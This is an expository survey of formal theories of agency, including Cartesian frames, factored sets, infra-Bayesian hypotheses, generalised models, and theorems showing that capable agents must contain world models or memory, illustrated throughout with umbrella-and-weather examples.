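Garrabrant also defines an agent that can choose which of two other agents to be. Such an agent can control something that neither of the two controls. For example, someone who can only carry an umbrella doesn't control whether there is one, and neither does someone who can only leave it behind, but an agent that can choose to be either of them does. *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* (Garrabrant, 2020) wrongly claimed that such an agent controls only what at least one of the two controls, and Ramana Kumar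 posted another counterexample.

### Time as a series of frames

A single frame may cover a year of an agent's life, with each row a plan for that year. Garrabrant represents what the agent learns during the year by moving its early choices into the environment, one after another.

Suppose Yosef and Zoe pick a three-digit binary number. Yosef picks the first digit, then Zoe the second, then Yosef the third. Yosef's table has eight rows because he has two choices for the first digit and, for each, four plans for the third (0, 1, copy Zoe's digit or reverse it). It has four columns because Zoe can pick 0, pick 1, copy Yosef's first digit or reverse it. Yosef doesn't observe Zoe's digit in this table, because in two of the columns her digit depends on his first digit.

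Once Yosef's first choice is part of the environment, the columns are the four pairs of first and second digits. The rows are the 2⁴ = 16 rules for choosing the third digit based on the first two. Yosef now observes Zoe's digit but no longer controls the first digit.

Garrabrant proves that, as time passes, an agent can only lose control of facts and can only gain observations. The modeller has to supply the order in which choices move into the environment, so this is more a way to represent time than a way to discover it.

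### What a frame assumes and leaves out

The rows list what an agent could do, but the frame doesn't specify which one it will choose. The driver's country road is better than the highway in all weather, yet taking the highway is still a valid row. The frame also doesn't represent beliefs, because it assigns no probabilities to the columns. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest adding these probabilities so that the theory could describe an agent that maximises expected utility. They expect utilities to be easier to add, and the driver's table already contains some.

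They also propose several uses for the theory in philosophy. One is to study whether rational individuals can form an irrational group. Since a frame can treat the group as an agent with its own options, we could judge it by the same standard as its members. Another is to address the statistician Leonard Savage's problem of how we know that the best act in a simplified description of a decision is still the best in a more detailed one. These are plans for research, and the paper doesn't solve either problem.

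A commenter on Garrabrant's first post objected to the assumption that the agent can choose freely, asking where this freedom is supposed to be if prior causes determine what the agent does. Shah agrees that a frame can't be applied directly to deterministic physical laws, and describes it as a model of how agency looks from the inside. Garrabrant and colleagues note that decision theory also takes acts as basic, and cite Richard Jeffrey's definition of an act as something the agent can make true if he pleases. So the assumption is a normal one, but it doesn't help Emmy, the embedded agent, work out what would happen if she did something she won't do, because whoever writes down a frame has already filled in the cells for those actions.

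Another commenter objected that the laws of physics don't seem to turn two different states into the same state. If the possible worlds were complete physical descriptions, every cell would be different, and the table would only record which row and column were chosen. An agent with two or more options would then observe nothing, because no row could match one row in some columns and a different row in others. Such an agent can therefore observe something only if the descriptions of the worlds omit some details, and the theory doesn't determine which details to omit.

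The definition also fits things that nobody considers agents. Shah applies it to the atmosphere, which can "choose" whether to trap sunlight, while the ice sheets in its environment may or may not melt. The world is hot if both happen, neutral if one does and cool if neither does. The atmosphere can ensure that the world is at least neutral and can prevent it from being hot, though it controls nothing. Shah chose the example because it is unnatural, and warns readers not to expect a method for finding agents inside a neural network. Somebody has to decide which part of the world to treat as an agent before the frame can describe that agent's position.

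Garrabrant was dissatisfied for a different reason, which he explained on AXRP. A frame assumes that we can change the agent's option without changing the environment's, and vice versa. He came to think that this independence should be derived rather than assumed. That led him to orthogonality and then to factored sets, where the independence follows from the factors.

He has since partly returned to frames. In *Boundaries vs Frames*, he wrote that factored sets were largely an attempt to find "the one true underlying factorization", and that he no longer expects things to be so simple. We may need to reason with several frames at once, even when no single factorization underlies them all.

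## Can these starting objects be translated into one another?

Someone who reasons with several frames or theories at once needs to know how much is lost when one description is translated into another. A simple test is to translate an object into a different formalism and back. If this always returns the original object, the translation loses nothing. Most translations between histories, variables, partitions and frames fail this test. They usually lose something that one theory assumes and another is meant to derive, such as the order of events or which variable is somebody's choice.

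### From histories to frames and back

Hutter's policies and environments can be turned into a frame by making every deterministic policy a row and every deterministic environment a column. A deterministic environment returns one percept after each action, so each pair produces one complete action-observation history, which goes in the cell. If a person sees the weather and then decides whether to carry an umbrella, and the day ends there, the rows are the four plans for responding to the weather and the columns are rain and sun. This is Garrabrant's table for the person who looks first.

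The table has no probabilities. We could try to restore them by giving each column a probability, but this adds more than the translation took away. Suppose the weather comes after the choice and may depend on it. There are then four deterministic environments, and at least two ways of giving them (invented) probabilities that make the chance of rain 0.3 whatever the person does:

| Deterministic environment | Weather that ignores the umbrella | Weather that reacts to the umbrella |
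|---|---|---|
| Always rain | 0.3 | 0 |
| Always sun | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Rain only if the person carries an umbrella | 0 | 0.3 |
| Rain only if they don't | 0 | 0.3 |

In Hutter's theory these are the same environment, and no amount of experience could distinguish them, because the person takes only one action a day. But they differ in what would have happened on a rainy day if the person had left their umbrella at home. Weather that doesn't depend on the umbrella would still have been rainy, while weather that does would have been sunny. Alexander Appel describes the same redundancy in infra-Bayesian hypotheses, and treats versions that predict the same observations as equivalent.

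Going back is easy if each cell contains a full history with its labels, since the history shows the order of events. In *Time in Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant represents a moment by a partition that groups together all worlds that are the same up to that moment, so later moments give finer partitions. Going back is hard from a bare table, which shows only which cells contain the same world. Garrabrant compares this case to turning a game's table back into a tree. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* uses the example of the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses.

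Some of the order of events can't be recovered from the tables. In the table for the person who chooses blind, all four cells are different, and they would be the same four cells whether the weather came before the choice or after it, unaffected by the choice. In the table for the person who looks first, the repeated cells show that the umbrella can depend on the weather. But the table would be the same if the person had written instructions for rain and for sun the night before and a robot had carried them out in the morning.

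Some frames don't come from histories. Garrabrant suggests studying frames that are a "partition into rectangles", which means that whenever two cells contain the same world, so do the other two corners of the rectangle they span. Every frame made of complete histories has this property. If two policy-environment pairs produce the same history, both policies and both environments are consistent with it at every step, so swapping partners produces that history again. Shah's table for two players and a red button lacks this property, because "pressed" fills exactly three of its four cells. The cells don't record who pressed the button, as a complete history would.

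Passing the test isn't enough, as this table of five worlds shows:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | v | v | w |
| Row 2 | x | z | w |
| Row 3 | x | y | y |

Every world in this table fills a rectangle, but no sequence of recorded moves produces the table. If the worlds were histories, they would first differ in either an action or an observation. An action would divide the rows into groups with no world in common, because each history records which action the agent took. But rows 1 and 2 share w, and rows 2 and 3 share x, so no such division exists. An observation would divide the columns in the same way, but columns 1 and 2 share v, and columns 2 and 3 share y, so that division doesn't exist either.

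Garrabrant suggests, as future work, a way to find time in a frame without adding it by hand. The method is to list the pairs of partitions U and V for which part of the agent could choose the answer to U while observing the answer to V. For example, the person who looks first could choose whether to carry an umbrella while observing whether it rains. When U is more detailed, the agent can generally observe less, and Garrabrant thinks the boundary between possible and impossible pairs "looks a lot like time".

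### From variables to partitions

A random variable on a finite set of outcomes gives a partition, which groups together the outcomes where the variable has the same value. Partitions preserve which variables determine which others, but not the probabilities or the names of the values. For example, temperature in Celsius and temperature in Fahrenheit give the same partition.

Exact copies of a variable also merge, as with the rain gauge that is never wrong. In a model of Newcomb's problem made of variables, the predictor's forecast and the agent's choice are two variables that always agree, and we can ask which of them the money depends on. Garrabrant told Filan, in *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, that if the predictor is perfect there is just one "variable-ish thing", what the agent does, and it goes into both how the boxes are filled and which are chosen. After the translation,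 we can no longer ask which copy matters, which is a serious loss for someone who believes that the difference between a forecast and an act is the whole problem.

Expressed as a partition, a redundant latent in Wentworth and Lorell's sense is a common coarsening of the two observables, meaning a question whose answer follows from the answer to either of them. On the four umbrella outcomes, the only common coarsening of "is it raining?" and "is there an umbrella?" is the question with only one possible answer.

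Suppose the umbrella always matches the weather, so two of the four outcomes have probability zero. "Rain" is then an exactly redundant latent, because a statement about random variables only has to hold with probability 1. Partitions have no probabilities, so the zero-probability outcomes remain in the set until we delete them. Once we do, "rain" and "umbrella" are the same partition of the two remaining outcomes, and it is their common coarsening.

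In Garrabrant's theory, the order in time depends on whether the modeller keeps outcomes that never happen. With all four outcomes, "rain" and "match" are factors and rain is strictly before the umbrella, but with only two outcomes there is one factor and neither question comes first. If the person sometimes forgets the umbrella but never carries one in the sun, three outcomes remain, and because three is prime, no factorization with two factors exists. The factored space models of Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by putting the factors on a larger hidden set. That set has to contain every combination of factor values, but the observable outcomes needn't include every combination of observed values.

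On such a space, a version of Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem follows from the definitions without probabilities. Let X₁ and X₂ be orthogonal given Λ, and let Λ′ be a common coarsening of X₁ and X₂.

1. Fix one value of Λ. Any set of factors that settles X₁ also settles Λ′, so the conditional factor history of Λ′ lies inside that of X₁.
2. For the same reason, it lies inside that of X₂.
3. X₁ and X₂ have no factor in common given Λ, so the conditional factor history of Λ′ is empty.
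4. A variable that depends on no factors has only one possible value. Λ therefore determines Λ′.

The measurement of errors doesn't carry over from random variables to partitions. If someone's umbrella matches the weather nine times in ten, Wentworth and Lorell can say how many bits "rain" falls short of being redundant, but the partitions are the same as for someone who decides whether to carry an umbrella by tossing a coin.

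Translating a joint distribution into a factored space can also lose information about independence. As Garrabrant and colleagues note, every distribution on a finite set has a factored space model with a single factor, so a translation always exists, but this one gives no information about independence. More informative models can still leave out independences that rely on exact probabilities, like those of the fair coin. In their example, which works like a cipher, someone flips a message's bits wherever a key of random bits has a 1. Because the key bits are exactly fair, the result is statistically independent of the message, and a spy who intercepts it learns nothing about the message. But the result's factor history includes the message's, so the two are structurally dependent.

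### Frames, causal graphs and factored spaces

A frame can be translated into a factored space without losing anything in its table. The table's cells are all the pairs of an agent option and an environment option, so they form a factored space with two factors. The possible world in each cell is the value of a variable on that space.

This doesn't necessarily make the agent a factor of the set of worlds. If the person chooses without looking, the four cells correspond to four different worlds, and the agent's choice corresponds to the question "is there an umbrella?", which is a factor. If the person looks first, eight cells correspond to only four worlds. Someone who knows only that it is raining and there is an umbrella can't tell whether the person always carries one or carries one only in rain. The choice of row is therefore defined only on the larger set of cells, not on the set of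 worlds.

A factored space becomes a frame once somebody decides which factors belong to the agent. Three factors can be divided between agent and environment in eight ways, including giving all of them to one side, and the space doesn't determine which division to use. If the factors are "rain" and "match", and we give "match" to the agent, the agent can choose whether the umbrella matches the weather but doesn't control whether there is an umbrella.

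The definition of a subagent changes between frames and factored sets. In a frame, roughly, a member is a subagent of a team if the member can affect the world only through the team. The definition for factored sets treats the member and the world alike, and Garrabrant acknowledged to Filan that "maybe there's something lossy there".

Causal graphs translate into factored spaces too, and the theorems for this translation are published. For each variable, Garrabrant and colleagues create one factor for every combination of values that its direct causes can have. In the graph with an arrow from rain to umbrella, rain has no causes and gets one factor. The umbrella gets two factors, one for what the person does if it rains and one for what they do if it is sunny. The three factors have two values each, so the set has eight elements. These are also the eight cells of the frame for the person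 who looks first, with the choice of row split into a plan for rain and a plan for sun.

The translation preserves a lot. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that:

- each distribution that fits the graph corresponds to exactly one distribution with independent factors;
- the graph separates two sets of variables, given a third, exactly when they are structurally independent given it;
- one variable is an ancestor of another, meaning that a chain of arrows leads from it to the other, exactly when it is strictly before the other.

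This construction takes the direction of time from the arrows we draw. If we draw the arrow from the umbrella to the rain, it puts the umbrella first. Factored spaces also can't always be translated back into graphs, because some represent patterns of independence that no graph can, such as those of the two weather apps and their average. The spaces get large, too. A yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 factors of its own.

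The construction also commits us to something that the data can't confirm. The person who looks at the sky carries an umbrella with probability 0.9 in rain and 0.1 in sun. The graph's factored space treats these as two independent sources of randomness, while the space with factors "rain" and "match" has a single source for both. The two spaces imply different probabilities for the person's plan:

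| Plan | Separate factors for rain and sun | One factor, "match" |
|---|---|---|
| Carry only in rain | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| Always carry | 0.09 | 0 |
| Never carry | 0.09 | 0 |
| Carry only in sun | 0.01 | 0.1 |

Both columns reproduce the four original probabilities. For example, "umbrella, rain" has probability 0.3 × (0.81 + 0.09) = 0.27 with separate factors and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 with a single factor. But if it rained and the person carried an umbrella, the chance that they would have left it at home in the sun is 0.81/0.9 = 0.9 with separate factors and 1 with a single factor. The same gap appeared when the weather reacted to the umbrella, but here it concerns the agent rather than the environment.

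In the larger space, "match" depends on all three factors, so it isn't orthogonal to rain. The independence of rain and match, which let Garrabrant infer that rain comes first, now holds only by coincidence. The graph couldn't represent this independence, so the translation couldn't build it into the larger space.

### From a joint distribution to an environment

Wyeth and Hutter's env map divides joint probabilities. If we ignore the order of events, it gives a misleading probability of about 0.79 for rain after the person takes an umbrella. To use the map correctly, we need to know which variable is the choice and what the person knew when making it, and the distribution doesn't contain either fact.

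The four probabilities fit just as well with the roles reversed. If we treat the weather as the agent's action and the umbrella as the percept, the environment produces an umbrella 90% of the time after rain and 10% of the time after sun. The weather is then an agent that can strongly influence umbrellas.

*Discovering agents* gets the missing information from experiments and represents the results as extra arrows between the mechanisms behind the variables. The algorithm labels a variable as a decision if an arrow of the relevant kind enters its mechanism, and as a goal if one leaves it. It then assigns decisions and goals to the same agent if a chain of these arrows connects them. So the algorithm starts from the graph of mechanisms, which contains much more information than a joint distribution of the ordinary variables.

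Translation loses different information when an agent has beliefs about many possible distributions. Meulemans and colleagues consider whether an agent could replace its beliefs about universes, which include both its own behaviour and its surroundings, with beliefs about environments only. The obvious way is to give each environment the total weight of all the universes that contain it. But different universes with the same environment must differ in the agent's policy, and adding their weights hides this difference.

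Suppose the traveller who doesn't know which country they are in could also be in a third, with all three equally likely. The third country is as rainy as the wet one, but people there carry umbrellas with probability 0.1, as in the dry one. Before the translation, the chance of rain is 0.74 if the traveller carries an umbrella and 0.47 if they don't. After it, the wet country's weather has probability two thirds, and the chance of rain is 0.57 either way. The translation preserves the traveller's beliefs about the weather but loses the evidence their own behaviour gives about it.

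### Four types of hypothesis in a square

The most developed set of translations is one that Appel worked out for infra-Bayesian hypotheses, where an infradistribution takes the place of an ordinary probability distribution. Appel arranges four types of hypothesis in a square:

| | First person | Third person |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic | A starting state, and a rule that gives the next observation and state for each state and action | A starting state, and a rule that gives the next state for each state |
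| Static | A rule that gives an infradistribution over action-observation histories for each policy | An infradistribution over everything that ever happens |

A first-person hypothesis takes the agent's behaviour as an input, while a third-person hypothesis includes it among the facts about the world. A dynamic hypothesis describes one step at a time, and a static one describes all of time at once. Hutter's environments are first-person, and the universes of Meulemans and colleagues are third-person.

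There are eight translations, one in each direction along each side. To go from dynamic to static, we apply the rule repeatedly. Going from static to dynamic is harder, because with ordinary probabilities it works directly only if the present state contains everything in the past that matters for the future. Appel avoids this requirement by putting the entire future into the starting state as a hidden "destiny", which each step reveals a little more of. This solution is general, but Appel admits that it is a bit of a cheat.

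We go from first person to third by allowing every policy without assigning any of them a probability. We go from third person to first by updating on the policy or action and reading off the observations. The update keeps the part of each distribution that fits the action and converts the remaining probability into the highest possible reward, 1. Because the agent plans for the worst case, it tends to ignore distributions in which the action was unlikely, since their expected reward is now high, and to consider those in which it takes the action.

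The umbrella example shows when this works. Suppose the person who chooses blind gets a reward of 1 for matching the weather and believes a single distribution in which they carry an umbrella with probability 0.01. Updating on "umbrella" gives a value of 0.01 × 0.3 + 0.99 = 0.993, and updating on "no umbrella" gives 0.99 × 0.7 + 0.01 = 0.703. The person therefore carries the umbrella, only because the hypothesis gave that choice such a low probability.

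We can replace this with a set of two distributions, one in which the person certainly carries an umbrella and one in which they certainly don't. Carrying it is worth 0.3 in the first and 1 in the second, so its worst case is 0.3. Leaving it behind is worth 1 in the first and 0.7 in the second, so its worst case is 0.7. The person therefore sensibly leaves it at home.

Appel gives the example of an agent that can go left, for a reward of 0.4, or right, for 0.5. The agent believes that it goes right only when cosmic rays have corrupted its decision, in which case the reward is 0. An ordinary evidential reasoner keeps going left because going right would be bad news. Appel's agent goes right if this belief is a single distribution. It also goes right if it instead has a distribution for each intention, each with a small chance that cosmic rays reverse the decision, but in that case it does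 so because right is actually better. Appel concludes that a third-person hypothesis should be radically uncertain about what the agent will do.

That is also the condition for a lossless translation. For a third-person static hypothesis to be unchanged after being translated into first person and back, it must specify what would happen under each policy and make no prediction about which policy the agent follows. The ordinary joint distribution over rain and umbrella fails because it predicts what the person will do.

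The translations also need the right kind of state, which depends on how the agent can affect the world:

- If the world can respond to the policy itself, as in the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, a state consists of a policy and a history that the policy could produce. Appel calls this case acausal.
- If the world responds only to actions, a state is a deterministic environment. This is the causal case.
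- In the pseudocausal case, which lies between them, a state is just a history. The agent affects the world by making some histories impossible, and counterfactual mugging fits this description.

In each case, translating from one corner of the square to the opposite corner gives the same result by either route. *Proofs Theorems 2 3* proves this for the acausal and pseudocausal cases by defining a property for each corner and checking that translating along any side and back returns the original object. Appel has a separate theorem for the causal case.

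Translations between the three cases don't always preserve the agent's values. A pseudocausal hypothesis becomes a causal one without loss if we add Nirvana, the imaginary reward for doing what the predictor didn't expect, as an extra state. Translating an acausal hypothesis into a pseudocausal one discards the policy, and predictors can then be wrong. Appel imagines an agent that the god Anubis judges after its death by what it would do in some very unlikely situation in the afterlife. If the situation has a probability of 0.001, a wrong judgement can deprive the agent of nearly all its reward, while the chance of exposing the mistake adds only about 0.001 to its expected reward. The translation preserves the agent's values only if a misprediction with large effects is also likely to be exposed, or if the agent's ordinary rewards are small compared with Nirvana.

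The square has a third-person side, but the states in its theorems still consist of policies, actions and observations. If the states consisted of particles, as a physicist's would, someone would first have to identify the agent's actions among them. Appel doesn't show how to do this, and lists other open problems: agents that can die, agents with unreliable memories, and third-person hypotheses that describe different kinds of things but imply the same first-person beliefs. Appel suggests that Cartesian frames might help here.

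Under ordinary probabilities, any environment with hidden states has an equivalent that refers only to actions and observations. Appel's preliminary findings suggest that this isn't true for sets of distributions, where hidden states seem to allow behaviour that no environment without them can reproduce.

### Generalised models as a common language

We could translate all the formalisms into a single one instead of translating each into each of the others. Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, proposed generalised models for comparing the world models an AI system might have before and after it learns something new. A generalised model has three parts: a set of features, such as "temperature"; a set of allowed combinations of their values; and a probability distribution that may cover only some of these combinations. A feature can also have no value, which suits the world where a meteor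 strikes before the person is born and the question of whether they carried an umbrella has no answer.

Armstrong's equivalence between Cartesian frames and a class of generalised models is easiest to see with three features: the agent's option, the environment's option and the possible world. A combination is allowed if its world is the one the frame assigns to that pair of options, and the probabilities are left unspecified. In the example of the person who chooses blind, four of the sixteen combinations are allowed.

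The maps between models must also correspond. A map from one frame to another sends each row of the first to a row of the second, and each column of the second back to a column of the first, so that matching cells contain the same world. A map between generalised models is a relation, which only lists which combinations go together. Because it has no built-in direction, one relation can represent both halves of the map between frames.

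The relation must also respect probabilities, so any group of combinations in one model can be at most as probable as everything related to it in the other. Suppose Alice describes the day by the weather and the umbrella, and Bob by the weather and whether the umbrella matches it. The relation pairs each of Alice's four combinations with a different one of Bob's, so the two combinations in each pair must have the same probability. In *Generalised models*, Armstrong interprets such a relation as an underlying reality, with both models as consistent facets of it.

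However, the relation doesn't determine this reality. *Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models*, written by a category theorist in 2022, points out that a relation specifies only whether two combinations are compatible, not how likely they are to occur together. Suppose one model contains only the weather, with a 0.3 chance of rain, and another only the umbrella, with a 0.34 chance that the person carries one. If all four combinations are compatible, the underlying model could describe either the person who looks at the sky or the one who doesn't. The probability of "umbrella, rain" is 0.27 for the first person and 0.102 for the second, and any value from 0 to 0.3 would fit.

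The critique suggests replacing the relation with a joint distribution that must reproduce each model's own probabilities. This would remove the ambiguity, though it is harder to do when a model's probabilities are incomplete. The critique finds that none of Armstrong's definitions properly captures an ordinary change of mind, in which new evidence leads to new probabilities. It concludes that the right class of maps has yet to be found, and that category theory can contribute little until it is. Armstrong was open about using categories mainly as an aid to thinking.

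*Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), a more recent attempt at a common language, is also incomplete. It aims to compare the designs of AI systems, but the layer that would describe how an agent interacts with its environment is still a proposal. The objects in that layer would be triples of a world, an agent and an environment, and the maps would show how one such interaction turns into the next.

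### What each translation keeps and loses

| Translation | Keeps | Loses, or needs someone to add | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histories to a frame | The result of each policy in each deterministic environment | Loses probabilities, and the order of events once the labels are gone | Follows from the definitions |
| A frame to histories | The table, if its worlds fit some order of moves | Needs the order of moves; some tables fit none | Follows from the definitions |
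| Variables to partitions | Which variables determine which others | Loses probabilities, names of values and the difference between exact copies | Follows from the definitions |
| A joint distribution to a factored space | The distribution | Loses independences that rely on exact probabilities, and all independences if there is only one factor | Published |
| A frame to a factored space | The whole table | Loses the direction of the subagent relation | Follows from the definitions; the change to subagents is published |
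| A factored space to a frame | Every combination of factors | Needs a decision about which factors are the agent's | Follows from the definitions |
| A causal graph to a factored space | Distributions, separations and ancestors | Loses nothing, but has no general way back | Published |
| A joint distribution to an environment | The chance of each percept after each action that can occur | Loses the policy; needs to know which variable is the choice and what the agent knew | Published |
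| Beliefs about universes to beliefs about environments | The total weight of each environment | Loses what the agent's actions reveal about its environment | Published |
| Third-person to first-person hypotheses | Everything, if the hypothesis covers each policy and predicts none | Loses any prediction of the agent's own policy | Published |
| A frame to a generalised model | The whole table | Loses nothing, but leaves the probabilities blank | Published |

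## Can the form of an agent be derived instead of assumed?

Most of these translations require someone to specify which part of the world is the agent. John Wentworth proposes to learn what agents are like from the processes that produce them. Evolution, training and competition keep systems that perform well and discard the rest. If every survivor must have a certain structure, theorists can derive that structure instead of assuming it.

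*Selection Theorems* (Wentworth, 2021) defines a selection theorem as any result about the structure that selection will favour in a broad class of environments. The theorem doesn't have to describe the selection process, and may just state a property that all the best systems share. Wentworth suggests looking for candidate theorems in biology, where organisms that stay in one place usually don't develop brains.

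### The three parts of a type signature

Wentworth uses "type signature" more broadly than Garrabrant's (A→O)→A, and divides an agent's type signature into three parts:

- **Representation:** the agent's main components, and the mathematical objects that describe them.
- **Interfaces:** what goes into and comes out of each component, including what passes between the agent and its environment.
- **Embedding:** how this abstract description relates to the physical system that implements it.

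*Understanding Selection Theorems* (2022) gives the example of a robot that wants a floor polished but, once it is polished, wants the polish removed. It keeps applying and removing polish, so its designer scraps it. A designer who keeps only the better prototypes will end up with robots with more stable preferences.

Coherence theorems show that, for bets, any strategy that is not dominated is equivalent to maximising expected utility under some probability distribution. A strategy is dominated if another does at least as well in every case and better in some.

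Suppose a person will pay 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and 70 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. A dealer sells them both tickets for $1.10. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the person loses 10 cents whether or not it rains. If they also sell tickets at their own prices, they would also lose money if the two prices added up to less than $1. To avoid a certain loss, their prices must add up to exactly $1, just as the probabilities of rain and no rain add up to 1.

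The theorem represents the system with a probability distribution and a utility function, both defined over the outcomes of bets. Observations update the distribution, and the outputs are actions. The theorem shows only that the system behaves as if it had these components, so it establishes little about how they are embedded in the system.

Wentworth notes that a selection theorem typically assumes some parts of the type signature and derives others. This one assumes the bets, their outcomes and a resource such as money. *Understanding Selection Theorems* argues that a better theorem would also derive the resource. Wentworth also argues that an agent with internal state may need several utility functions instead of one.

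Coherent beliefs also don't have to be true. Someone who prices the rain ticket at 90 cents and the other at 10 is coherent, even if the chance of rain is 0.3.

### What a goal can refer to

Wentworth also asks what the inputs to a goal are. Xu and Hubinger (2021), in *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, suppose a boundary between agent and environment, and distinguish four types of thing that a goal might refer to. For a person going out in the rain, these could be:

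- an action, such as carrying an umbrella;
- an observation, such as seeing that their coat is dry;
- a state of the environment, such as the coat being dry;
- an internal state, such as not worrying about the rain.

These goals can conflict. If the coat leaks down the back, where the person never looks, the third goal fails but the second does not. AIXI has the second type of goal, because its reward arrives in its percepts. The person who wants their old garden watered after moving away has the third type.

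Xu and Hubinger also separate the parts of an agent that depend on the consequences of its actions from those that depend on its own structure, and compare the safety of agents that reason in each way. They classify possible goals but don't derive which ones selection would favour.

### When competence requires a world model

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the theorem shows only that a good regulator's actions are a fixed function of the state. That function may give the same action in every state, so a person who carries an umbrella every day would count as having a model of the weather.

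Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result. They assume an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that never change. The agent sees the state and can get from any state to any other. They define a world model as an estimate of the probability of each next state, given the current state and action.

The agent is a policy whose inputs are a history and a goal. A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as finding an engineer and then alerting them, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of steps in the longest sequence. The agent has failure rate δ for goals up to depth n if its chance of achieving each one is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

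Their method recovers the probabilities by offering the agent choices. Suppose it rains each day with probability 0.3, and the agent can achieve its goal in either of two ways:

- press the left button, then see at most k rainy days out of 10;
- press the right button, then see more than k.

The probability of at most two rainy days is 0.38, so the right button is the best choice when k = 2. The probability of at most three is 0.65, so the left button is the best choice when k = 3. We can infer from where the agent switches that the chance of rain is about 0.3, without asking it for a probability.

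For a transition with true probability P, the error of the estimate is at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

If P is 0.3 and the failure rate is 0.1, the error at depth 101 is at most 0.07. For the same P, an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as an optimal agent still gives an error of at most 0.02 at depth 10,001. The bound is less informative for rare events. With a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 101, the bound for an event of probability 0.001 is nearly 0.005, almost five times the probability itself, so the agent may know almost nothing about how likely the event is.

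The result requires long-term goals. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must achieve immediately after its first action, no procedure can use its policy to bound the transition probabilities.

They also tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error shrank with depth at the rate the theorem predicts. But *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that success on only some goals doesn't generally identify the whole model, because the same policy can perform well in worlds with different transition probabilities. Its guarantees cover the transitions that success depends on.

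Richens and colleagues hope that safety researchers could extract world models from capable AI systems and use them to check plans. They caution that the theorem doesn't show how an agent uses its model, or whether it uses the model to plan at all. A lookup table that listed the right action for every goal and history would also satisfy the theorem.

### Agents that see only part of the world

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random. For these agents, the failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin for every either-or choice would achieve at least half the best possible success even though its choices revealed nothing.

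Simpler goals are enough if the agent doesn't randomise. Suppose it must choose between betting on one rainy day and betting on a run of dry days. If the chance of rain is 0.3, three dry days in a row have a probability of 0.34 and four have a probability of 0.24. An optimal agent therefore prefers to bet on three dry days over one rainy day, but on one rainy day over four dry days. From these two choices, we can infer that the chance of rain is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

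Cifuentes also proves that the agent doesn't need to see the state. The result holds even in a world where every state looks the same, because after the first choice an optimal agent can act at random until it has completed the required trials. Only the first choice requires knowledge of the probabilities. The goals also refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent in that world could be optimal while knowing nothing about the states. Cifuentes adds that the theorem might also fail if delays were penalized.

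*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) uses bets about future observations and assumes only that the agent does well on average. An agent's regret on a bet is how far its probability of winning falls short of the best possible, as a fraction of the best possible. If the chance of rain is 0.3, the best bet is sun, which wins with probability 0.7. An agent that bets on rain a tenth of the time wins with probability 0.66, so its regret is 0.04/0.7, or about 0.06. Low average regret therefore means the agent rarely makes the wrong bet when the odds are clearly uneven.

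But good betting doesn't reveal exact probabilities, because an agent should bet on sun whether its probability of sun is 0.7 or 0.9. To recover the number, Nayebi offers a choice between a bet on the event and a lottery with a known chance of winning. If an agent with no regret faces ten such lotteries, with chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, its choices reveal its probabilities with a typical error of at most 0.05.

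Nayebi's theorem about memory applies to the traveller, who is in either the wet country, where the probability of rain is 0.8, or the dry one, where it is 0.1. Suppose they learned which country they were in at the border and are now in a hotel room that looks the same in both. If their memory doesn't distinguish the two countries, they must bet the same way in each. Always betting on sun gives a regret of 0.75 in the wet country and none in the dry one, for an average of 0.375. Always betting on rain is worse, and mixing the bets doesn't help. A traveller with an average regret below 0.375 must therefore remember something that distinguishes the countries.

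A complete recording of the past would also meet this requirement, so the theorem limits what an agent can forget but doesn't determine how it organises its memory. Nayebi gets closer to a definite structure by also assuming that memory is minimal, meaning that it makes no distinctions beyond those the bets require. Two such agents with vanishing regret on the same bets must then have memories that differ only in their labels. Natural latents provide another convergence result, for agents that agree on predictions rather than agents that perform well on the same tests.

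Nayebi shows that even exact transition probabilities don't generally determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on a particular occasion. The same is true in the example of the weather that may or may not react to the umbrella.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for agents that must work out which of several environments they are in. If two environments require different actions at the same place, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have different memories there. Suppose the agent always reaches that place and, in each environment, loses at most a tenth as much as it would by choosing wrongly there. The total variation distance between the distributions of its memories in the two environments must then be at least 0.8, where 1 means that the distributions don't overlap.

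Yamin and colleagues tested this in a small maze with a fork, where the agent must go up or down to reach its goal. One version swaps the up and down controls, and the agent isn't told which version it is in.

| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No memory | 19% |
| Remembers the last few steps | 88% |
| Recurrent network, which carries a memory forward | 75–78% |
| No memory, but told the version | 100% |
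| Recurrent network, told the version | 78% |

When the agents first reached the fork, a classifier couldn't identify the version from their internal states. No agent could have known the version yet, so none could meet the theorem's standard of near-optimality at that point. After the agents had tried a direction and returned, the classifier was right at least 97% of the time for those with memory and 50% of the time for the one without.

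The success rates are weaker evidence. An agent without memory could succeed 50% of the time by always making the same choice at the fork, so the memoryless agent's 19% success rate partly reflects trouble in training. The recurrent network also failed 22% of the time when it already knew the version.

### The part that remains assumed

In *Agent*, the research group Dovetail lists five parts of an agent: a boundary, input and output channels, a world model, values, and a mechanism for choosing actions. Coherence theorems derive something like values and a choice rule, and the newer theorems derive a world model or a memory. All of these theorems assume the boundary and the channels. Nayebi also assumes an extra output channel for placing bets, and this channel has no effect on the world.

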